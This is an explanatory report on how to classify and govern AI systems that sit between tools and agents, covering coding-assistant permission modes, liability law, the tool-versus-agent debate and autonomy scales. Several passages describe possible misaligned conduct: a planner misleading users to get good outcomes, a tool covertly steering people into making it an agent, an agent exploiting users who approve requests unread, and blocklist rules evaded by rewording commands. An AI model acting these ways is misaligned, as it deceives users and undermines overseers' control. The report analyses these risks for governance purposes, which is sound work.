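# Managing the risks of AI systems that are neither passive tools nor autonomous agents

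## What lies between a tool and an agent

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose part of what they do and leave the rest to a person. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files by itself but asks before running commands, a car that steers and brakes on a motorway while its driver watches the road, and some weapons. These systems are awkward to govern because many rules on testing, supervision and compensation for harm are written for either a tool that a person controls or a machine that acts alone.

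### A coding assistant and the people around it

One example is Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. It consists of a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. When a programmer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", the assistant runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and changes the relevant files, and runs the tests again.

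A setting determines how much of this the assistant does without asking the programmer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a mode called "Accept edits", in which the assistant changes files immediately but asks for approval before most commands (instructions to run a program). But according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software also runs a few file commands in this mode without asking, including one that deletes files, as long as the files are in folders opened to the assistant.

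Four parties share the decisions.

| Party | What it decides |
|---|---|
| User (the programmer) | The task, the permission mode, the answer to each request for approval, when to interrupt |
| Model | Which files to read and change, which commands to propose, when the work is finished |
| Developer of the scaffold | Which tools the model has, which commands need no approval, the starting mode, which changes a user can undo |
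| Deployer (for instance the programmer's employer) | Which modes and commands its staff may use at all |

These shares can change. A user who answers a request with "Yes, and don't ask again" lets the system run similar commands in that project without asking, including in later sessions. The user also has to choose "accept edits" mode, because interactive sessions in recent versions normally start in "auto" mode, where a second model reviews most actions in the user's place and blocks those it classes as risky. An employer can turn off auto mode through settings that, according to Anthropic, staff cannot override.

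An approval can also cover less than it seems to. When the programmer approves a command to run the tests, those tests may include code that the model wrote earlier without asking. The effect of the command then depends partly on edits that nobody approved.

### The tool frame and the agent frame

People describe AI systems that fall between tools and agents using two competing assumptions. One, the tool frame, is that a system only produces what its user asks for and the user decides everything that follows. The other, the agent frame, is that a system pursues goals by choosing and carrying out its own actions. This distinction is older than today's assistants, and people still disagree about whether tools and agents really differ in kind.

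Each frame suits some cases. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares two requests. In the first, a user asks a model to draft an email, reads the draft and decides whether to send it. The tool frame describes this well. In the second, a user tells a system to book the cheapest flight to a conference, and the system searches several airlines, compares prices, enters the payment details and buys a ticket without further input. This is much closer to the agent frame, because the user set the goal and the system worked out how to achieve it.

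The coding assistant in Accept edits mode can be both an agent and a tool within a minute, because it changes files itself but only proposes commands. It is an intermediate system, which in this report means a capable system that chooses some of its own steps but has limits on its scope, its permitted actions or how far it may go without human involvement. A narrow agent, such as a trading algorithm, acts without step-by-step instruction but only in one domain.

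Whether a product counts as an agent depends on the definition used. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in research or industry. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires the language model to direct its own process and tool use. The coding assistant meets Anthropic's definition fairly well. Whether it meets OpenAI's depends on how many questions it can ask its user and still count as working independently.

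### Autonomy, capability and generality

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up three properties. Capability is how well a system performs a task. Generality is the range of tasks and domains it can handle. Autonomy is how far its design lets it operate without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something developers choose, since they can make the same model, with the same tools and environment, consult its user constantly or hardly ever.

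Their examples show that autonomy and capability can vary separately. One is a program whose only tool is a calculator. It runs in the background all day, working through large volumes of sums with nobody watching, so it has high autonomy even though it can do almost nothing. Another is a model with excellent test scores that must consult its user before every action, which makes it highly capable but gives it very little autonomy.

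AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players, is the clearest example of a system with little generality. It chose its own moves and played superbly, though a person had to place the stones for it, and it could do nothing else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore rate it as fairly autonomous but at the bottom of the range for generality.

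Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also track efficacy, a property that none of the three captures. It is how much a system can change in its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. A financial program that executes trades worth millions has more efficacy than one that only recommends trades, even if both are equally good at picking shares. AlphaGo scores low on efficacy because the worst it could do was lose a game. The same model can therefore warrant very different precautions once a scaffold connects it to a bank account or a hospital's records.

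### How a scaffold works

A language model on its own cannot delete a file or buy a ticket, because it only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how software turns that text into action in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The software first assembles a long prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the assistant may do without permission, some facts about the computer, and the user's request.

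The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle repeats until a reply contains no further request. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so one sentence from the user may set off a long chain of actions.

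Most of the limits on an intermediate system apply after the model proposes an action and before the action is executed. In Claude Code, the scaffold checks each proposed action against the permission rules before anything runs. Because these rules determine what happens to a proposal, they are a safeguard that does not depend on the model's good behaviour, unlike written instructions, which affect only what the model is likely to propose.

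The controls on what these systems can do still have gaps. A rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which send code to a shared server, will not catch the same operation written another way, and Anthropic warns users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary. In Codex, the sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, covers only the command tool that OpenAI supplies. Other suppliers have to provide protections for their own tools, so they also hold a share of the control.

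### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. In Accept edits mode, a programmer is in the loop for most commands but on the loop for edits, which go ahead without approval, though the programmer can press the escape key to halt the work.

A person on the loop needs to notice a problem and have time to act. Claude Code eases this requirement for file edits by saving a copy of each file before changing it, so the programmer can review the changes afterwards and restore an earlier version. No such copy exists for actions that affect other systems, such as a company's database or a live website, so approval beforehand matters much more for those actions. In auto mode, a model decides whether to approve actions in place of a person, and the programmer can still interrupt.

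### Three kinds of liability

Suppose the assistant proposes a command to delete old test data, the programmer approves it, and the command wipes a customer's live database. The customer wants compensation. If no contract settles the matter, a lawyer would consider three kinds of liability.

To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable harm. When control is shared, each defendant can point to the control that others had. The programmer can point out that the action they approved looked like routine tidying, the employer that it bought a reputable product and didn't change the settings, and the developer that its scaffold asked for a person's approval before acting and got it.

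Foreseeability is a smaller obstacle to compensation than one might expect, at least in English law. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a hypothetical household robot that passes every test and then injures an infant for unknown reasons. The makers need not have foreseen how the injury would happen, since it may be enough that a robot moving around a home could foreseeably hurt a child. But if they took every reasonable precaution, they did not breach their duty, and the family may receive no compensation.

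Much therefore depends on what care each party owed, and the Law Commission considers those duties unclear in AI supply chains. Its example is a hospital's diagnostic system. The healthcare provider can stop using the system at any time but had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data may have shaped the system heavily but has no contact with patients.

Product liability makes a maker or seller answer for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. The Law Commission explains that this is partly meant to put the cost on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. Shared control makes the defect hard to locate, because a model that works safely under one employer's settings may do damage under another's, and the user's instructions are part of the cause. English law presents a plainer obstacle, since strict liability of this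 kind probably does not cover pure software. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports this as the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Whittaker helped prepare the statement as a member of its expert group.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for the wrongful acts of another who acts on its behalf, as an employer is for an employee. The taskforce rules it out for the acts of an AI system itself, because an AI is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which someone else would be liable. An employer remains liable for a human employee who uses AI carelessly. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers it plausible that courts in the United States could extend the doctrine to AI agents acting for "designers or users". It is hard to tell which of the two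 an intermediate system acts for, because it works on a task set by its user within limits set by its designer.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI agents may resemble ordinary products more than people assume, and that negligence and product liability law can handle them with targeted adjustments. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) also thinks existing English law is broadly adequate, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the taskforce's statement is not binding. The taskforce considers a developer or deployer very likely to be liable when an AI acts autonomously and does harm, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), much will still depend on how autonomous the system was and how closely somebody supervised it, or should have. With an intermediate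 system, both of these are in dispute.

### How a limited system could contribute to severe harm

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect highly specialised agents to cause trouble within their own domains but think they are unlikely to affect many sectors at once. This gives some support for saving the heaviest precautions for systems that can do nearly everything. Their view is probably right for AlphaGo, but it could be wrong for other systems in at least three ways.

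One thing that lies between a tool and an agent is a system with great capability in a single dangerous domain, most obviously finding and exploiting flaws in software. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites Anthropic's assessment that models now surpass all but the most skilled people at this. Those models are general, but a system that could do nothing else would be just as useful to an attacker.

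Speed and scale also matter. Kolt (2026) warns that the usual ways of keeping an agent in check, such as monitoring, may fail for AI agents that operate at "unprecedented speed and scale". An error that does little harm once can do a great deal if a system repeats it thousands of times before anyone checks, or if thousands of firms run the same system and it errs for all of them on the same day. A human supervisor is little help if the system acts faster than they can read.

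A narrow system can also cause harm as part of a larger system. Ramakrishnan cites research on AI agents that already manage large financial portfolios and recommend military actions, and similar use is expected in energy and transport networks. The Law Commission describes a smaller case, in which two competing firms' pricing agents interact and end up colluding without either firm knowing. Neither agent needs any skill beyond setting prices, and inspecting either one alone might reveal nothing wrong.

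## Arguments over whether tools and agents are separate kinds

The argument over tools and agents began among people worried about a future AI far more capable than any human. Some thought developers could avoid most of the danger by building systems that only give advice. Others replied that powerful advice would be hard to make safe, and that systems that act would outcompete those that only advise. Both positions are relevant to intermediate systems, which can carry out part of the advice they give.

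### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied how to make superhuman AI benevolent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

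Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action scores highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can have the program display the action without carrying it out. He thought nearly all existing software allowed this, and that it should be "our default picture" of advanced AI.

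Karnofsky claimed only that a system that just reports its calculations has no goal of its own and therefore no reason to trick the person reading them. He had already called such a system "enormously dangerous" in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), an earlier exchange with the programmer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted.

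Tallinn objected that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent by writing a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked the tool for the best next step and carried out the answer. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably easy, but he doubted that sensible people would want it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car so that it could drive was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He recommended security measures against people who would build agents anyway to gain power.

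The 2012 essay also allowed for systems between tools and agents. Programmers could let a tool collect some data by itself if it needed more, and they could drop human review of particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Users of coding assistants now do much the same when they tell the software to stop asking for approval to run a certain kind of command. Such a system executes some of its own plan, so under Karnofsky's distinction it is partly a tool and partly an agent.

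### Whether advice is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in a reply the same year that a machine that "just shows you plans" sounds safe mainly because the description leaves out the hard parts. A general planner has to work out what the user wants, model the world, search for a plan and explain the result, and Karnofsky had not said how any of these would work. No program can check every possible action, so the search has to take shortcuts, and the answer will depend on those shortcuts as well as on the user's request.

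Explaining a recommendation is even harder. When a chess computer recommends a move, its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could reward the system for explanations that people understand or accept, but it would then choose its words for their effect on people. If they rewarded it only for good outcomes, it might score highest by telling the user something false that led to one.

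This is a strong reply to the claim that a tool has no reason to mislead. That claim holds if the display shows the calculation directly, as a route on a map nearly does, but not once the system selects what to show according to how people will react.

Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the default. Most software acts without waiting for a person's approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, factory robots move by themselves, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that give advice because those are the ones they deal with directly.

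### Why agents might outperform tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the fullest case against relying on tool AIs, in two parts that cover economics and intelligence.

The economic half uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person's share of the total time is h, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

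1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions (h = 0.5). Even an infinitely fast program could then only double the firm's speed. The firm therefore gains more from removing the supervisor as the program gets faster.

People can also make the result worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the programs suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

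The other half of the argument is that acting helps a system learn. A system that can choose its own examples may need far fewer of them. In one simple problem, the number needed to reduce the error to ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of one in a thousand would then take about ten examples instead of about a thousand. AlphaGo gained in a similar way. It first learned to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never arose in those games.

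Gwern adds a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can do as well as a tool by only answering questions, and it can do better where action helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

The two halves of Gwern's argument support each other less than they seem to. Many of the "actions" in the second half happen inside the machine or during its training, such as deciding which part of an image to examine. A developer could allow all of these and still sell a product that requires a person's approval before it spends money. The pressure to remove that person comes from the economic half, which applies only if the person is slow or error-prone and the machine's mistakes are minor enough to risk. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

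### A plan that includes the planner

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool AI might recommend turning itself into an agent. If someone asks how best to reach a goal, a good plan will make full use of their resources, including the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to make the AI an agent that pursues it. The plan might do this without saying so openly, by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

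Commenters objected that Google Maps does not behave like this, and that a tool with instructions to finish one task and stop would have no use for a permanent agent. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. He conceded that he had shown the effect only in a toy situation, and that working out how far it extends to real systems would be a much longer project.

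His argument assumes a planner that can include changes to itself in the plans it searches. Google Maps searches only roads, so it can't find a plan that changes itself, however good it gets. The argument is harder to rule out for a coding assistant, because the files it edits can include scripts that run later without anyone watching.

### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single agent. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he reasoned that AI systems perform tasks and come from research and development. Research and development is also a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it. Technology then improves faster and faster, until AI services cover nearly everything people want done, including creating new services.

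*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats agents as one class of product among many. In Drexler's view, nobody needs a machine that rewrites itself in pursuit of its own goals. He gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. He argues that general-purpose agents offer "no compelling value" over such services, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to machines.

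Drexler and Gwern disagree most directly about that last point. Drexler's argument depends on the important decisions being few and slow enough for people to keep making them without losing much, while Gwern's depends on human delay being a serious disadvantage. Each is probably right about different work. A firm choosing which market to enter loses little by waiting a day for its directors, but a firm trading on tiny price differences misses the trade if it waits a second. Drexler also warns in his report that the AI services he describes could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

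### Attempts to measure agency

These arguments depend on people being able to tell a tool from an agent. Two groups of researchers have tried to distinguish the two by calculation. Both start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to treat a system as having goals when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of what a system does. One treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule, such as "turn right at a wall". The other treats it as an agent that has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let D be the probability that the device explanations, averaged over many possible rules, give to the observed behaviour, and let G be the same for the agent explanations, averaged over possible goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

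P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Two candidate explanations of a thermostat predict the same switching. One is the rule "heat when the room is below the set temperature", and the other is the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". If each gives a probability of 0.9 to every switch that an observer sees, then after ten switches G and D are both about 0.35, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is exactly one half. More observations of the same kind will not change that probability.

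Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a marker moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the marker ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The odds for the agent explanation were higher still, at nearly 100,000 to one, when the marker took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because that balloon was so hard to reach by accident.

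In one case, the marker headed for one balloon and then switched to another. It looked like a device to an observer who assumed it had a single fixed goal, but like an agent if the observer allowed the goal to change.

The method also separates tools from agents differently than Karnofsky does. AlphaGo contains a network that picks a move from the current board, without looking ahead. The network is technically a fixed rule, but "it is trying to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its internal numbers would. A program that only displayed this network's suggestions would be a tool by Karnofsky's test and an agent by this method.

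MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two categories with a score. They imagine a goal-seeker whose success can range from always choosing the best action, through pure guesswork, to always choosing the worst. They then take the level of success that best predicts the real system and ask how much better than guessing that prediction is. For a single decision between n options, the formula is

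score = average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

where p(action) is the probability that the best-fitting goal-seeker gives to what the system actually did. Over several decisions, the scores add up.

Their worked example is a mouse choosing whether to go left or right for cheese, and a thermostat with a faulty sensor has the same structure. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the thermostat correctly switches on or off in 80% of cases. The goal-seeking model that best fits this behavior is also right 80% of the time. The average log probability it assigns to the thermostat's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the score, which is the difference, is about 0.19.

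A perfect thermostat scores 0.69, the maximum score for one choice between two options. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the score drops to zero because the thermostat can no longer affect the room. A thermostat that always picks the wrong setting also scores 0.69, since the measure only tracks how unlikely it is that the pattern is an accident. A high score is therefore weak evidence of intelligence or danger.

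Regulators could not simply run this test on a language model. The result depends on which outcomes the researchers choose to examine. If they score a system on the text it produces, any system that always gives the same answer to the same input can get the maximum, so the score is useless. If they leave out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score will be too low. The test also requires running different behaviours in the system's environment. MacDermott and colleagues could do this on a grid of forty squares, but they warn that the calculation may become intractable in larger settings.

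Another approach changes what the system's actions do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Kenton and colleagues (2023), under which an agent is a system that would behave differently if it knew its actions had different effects. If someone rewires a thermostat so that "on" cools the room, it will still switch on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat therefore fails this test despite its perfect score. A coding assistant would often pass, because it reads error messages and tries another command when the first one doesn't do what it expected. MacDermott and colleagues think such tests might separate real goals from behaviour that only fits a goal in familiar conditions.

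### Building non-agents on purpose

If agency comes in degrees, developers could try to keep it low. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called for this in 2023, and in 2025 he and his co-authors developed the idea as "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict events without acting to change them. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect the uncertainty of its answers.

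The main objection, which Tallinn put to Karnofsky, is that anyone with a good enough predictor can run it in a loop and carry out whatever it recommends. Gwern argues that they also have an economic reason to do so. Bengio and co-authors reply that a non-agent could guard other systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the estimate is above a set limit.

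This reply is more realistic than the 2012 proposal because it no longer requires the world to do without agents. But companies must accept the guard's delays and refusals, and someone has to define harm and set the limit. Another worry is that a system trained only to predict text can imitate agents. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model, did this. Scientist AI is designed to avoid the problem by explaining why people write what they write, whereas an ordinary language model imitates them. Its safety depends on whether that difference persists in a very capable system.

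### The predictions against what developers built

Karnofsky's default picture seemed accurate for about a decade. The first general AI systems to reach a mass audience were chatbots that answered questions and left people to act on the answers. One participant in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held eleven years after his essay, credited him with partly foreseeing this. But the participant thought Gwern was ultimately proving right, because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

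By 2026 that had plainly happened in programming. The loop that runs Codex is very close to Tallinn's "master" program, and it was easy and tempting to build. In its usual starting mode, Claude Code doesn't ask the user to approve most actions. Karnofsky underestimated how many reasonable people would want this.

His separation between calculating and executing has held up better, since a scaffold can still pause for the user's approval before it carries out what a model proposes. But he also expected users to see the alternatives, with their scores and likely consequences. Someone approving a command in a coding assistant may see only the command and the model's explanation of it.

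The evidence on Gwern's claim about intelligence is mixed. Language models gained much of their general ability by predicting human-written text, without acting or choosing their own examples. Developers have since added training by trial and error on tasks such as coding, which is closer to what Gwern expected. Armstrong's argument involved a tool recommending its own conversion into an agent, but people thought of this themselves.

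Drexler was right that companies would package AI as services for particular tasks, but he had imagined many specialised systems behind those services, whereas one general model now does the work of many. Four years after his report, he accepted that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought.

Karnofsky had also pointed out that the same program could work as a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best guesses for a person to choose from. Users of a coding assistant can now switch between the two in the middle of a task.

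## Scales of autonomy and the risk ratings built on them

If one program can work as either a tool or an agent, it may be more useful to ask how much of a task it does without a person than to ask which of the two it is. Engineers have used numbered levels to describe this since the 1970s, first for underwater robots, later for cars and now for AI agents. The scales look similar but measure different things, so a change that moves a system up one scale may not move it up another.

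### Ten levels for underwater robots

The best-known early scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance, in this case an undersea vehicle with cameras and mechanical arms. No robot of the time could do the underwater work alone, and steering every movement from the surface was difficult, so engineers let a computer control short parts of the task. With one prototype at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could program an arm to unscrew a nut. The arm gave the nut half a turn and pulled, then repeated the movement if it met more than a set resistance, which meant the nut was still on the bolt. The operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick.

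The ten levels describe how a person and a computer can divide such a job. At level 1, the person does everything until handing the job over to be carried out. The computer lists the options at level 2, suggests one at level 3, and at level 4 selects one that the person may still decline to use. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 it does the whole job, then reports what it did always (7), only if asked (8), or only if it decides the person should know (9). At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

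Between levels 5 and 6, the human moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. In Accept edits mode, Claude Code is at level 5 for most commands but nearer level 7 for file edits, because it changes the file first and the programmer sees the change afterwards.

Levels 1 to 6 of this scale concern who decides, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale also gives one number to a job that may have several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A car's collision warning automates the first two and leaves the driver to brake, whereas automatic emergency braking automates all four.

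The revised model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Several experiments are relevant to those decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compares levels in a simulated control task, and *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* makes a similar comparison using a simulated robotic arm, in both routine and abnormal conditions. Such experiments can show that dividing the work differently changes how well people perform, but not that ten is the right number of levels or that each level is a real step up from the last.

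Specialists still disagree about how useful the model is. David Kaber, a human factors researcher, questioned its value to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some places and extending it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than he expected.

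### Six levels for cars

The car industry uses a scale called J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. It divides driving into separate jobs and specifies who does each one.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over on failure | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
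| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The "limited conditions" are the system's operational design domain, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. At Level 2, a car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct any mistake. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take control when the system signals, which is called a handover. A Level 4 system does not need a driver ready to take over, because it can bring the car to a safe stop if something fails or it reaches the edge of its domain.

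Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system can drive. A shuttle that only circles one car park could therefore be Level 4, while a more useful car that needs a driver for emergencies could be Level 3. Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, rather than on a test. The level also doesn't predict the crash rate, which depends on how well a particular system drives.

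J3016 rates a feature while it is in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. This matters for AI assistants too, since they change modes more easily than cars do.

### Levels named after the user's role

Feng and colleagues apply five numbered levels to AI agents but name each one after what the user does. To illustrate their point that developers choose the level, they ask the same agent at each level to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

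At Level 1, the user is an *operator* who plans the research and finds the sources, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At Level 2, the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They split the work, and the user can take over any part at any time.

The agent leads from Level 3 on. At Level 3, the user is a *consultant* whom the agent might ask which studies deserve a closer look. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over. At Level 4, the user is an *approver* whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs permission for a consequential action. At Level 5, the user is an *observer* who can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

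Levels 3 and 4 can look similar to the user. Before writing up its findings, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Feng and colleagues worry that users who only confirm requests will stop reading them, and that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this to get risky actions approved. Even a well-behaved agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

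The level names can mislead anyone who compares scales. Lassiter and Bent compare Feng and colleagues' scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names levels after the AI's role. "Consultant" is Level 2 on the earlier scale, where it means that a person consults the AI, but Level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where it means that the AI consults a person. "Collaborator" is Level 3 on the earlier scale and Level 2 on the later one.

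### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent never exceeds the claimed level. An outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the non-profit evaluator METR, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later added a tool that could change a database, for instance, it would have to renew the certificate.

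Such a certificate could help a company combine agents from several developers. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it. A certificate could also show testers which component to examine, such as the part of a Level 3 agent that decides when to ask for help.

A lower autonomy rating may be weak evidence of safety. Some AI companies treat a system's ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that a Level 4 agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that needs no approval.

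They suggest determining the level with an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. If it fails, they repeat the tasks with a user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who gives advice, and so on down the scale until the agent succeeds. This could take five rounds, so testers might start at the level they expect and move up or down.

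But this procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability as well as on how much freedom its design allows. A careless agent that never consults anyone and gets most tasks wrong would fail the first round and receive a low autonomy level, even though it acts without supervision and is the kind of agent an inspector should catch. A better test would count how often the agent acts without asking, whether or not it succeeds. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as a sketch and have not run it.

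### Four ratings in place of one

A scale based on the user's role leaves out how much damage a system could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore rate four properties separately, each from 0 to 5. Their autonomy scale adapts the SAE levels, and their generality scale runs from a single task to every mental task people can do. On the third scale, goal complexity, a system at level 1 pursues one simple goal directly, one at level 4 balances many subgoals that may themselves be hard, and one at level 5 can also create its own goals and interpret vague instructions.

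They read the fourth property, efficacy, from a table.

| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people, as a chatbot does when someone follows its advice. Below the top row, the numbers follow a simple rule. If the three degrees of impact count as i = 1, 2, 3 and the three environments as e = 1, 2, 3, then

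efficacy = i + e − 1

One step up in impact therefore raises the rating by exactly as much as one step up in environment. Complete control over a simulation gets the same rating, 3, as a slight effect on the physical world. Equal ratings are hard to defend if the simulation is a board game and the slight effect is on a patient's drip. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the table as a starting point and accept that the weights may need adjusting, perhaps with additions for speed, scale and reversibility.

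They then use the four ratings to compare real systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A rule based on autonomy alone would treat AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alike, although their efficacy differs by two levels. The Waymo car scores highest or joint highest on every property except generality, where it scores lower because it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on three properties and has the same generality. Tools explain part of that difference, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the higher goal complexity to better reasoning.

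Each rating can inform different precautions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think periodic review may be enough for a system with little autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need constant monitoring and a way to override it. Efficacy indicates how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects testing, since it is easy to compare a summary with one a person wrote but much harder to judge a long plan that balances competing aims.

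Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based the profiles on their own judgement. They suggest possible measures, such as how long a person would need to do the tasks a system can complete, but leave consistent measurement to later work.

### From ratings to rules inside organisations

A company that uses AI agents has to turn ratings like these into decisions about who must approve a system and what safeguards it needs. Two proposals from July 2026 show how this might work.

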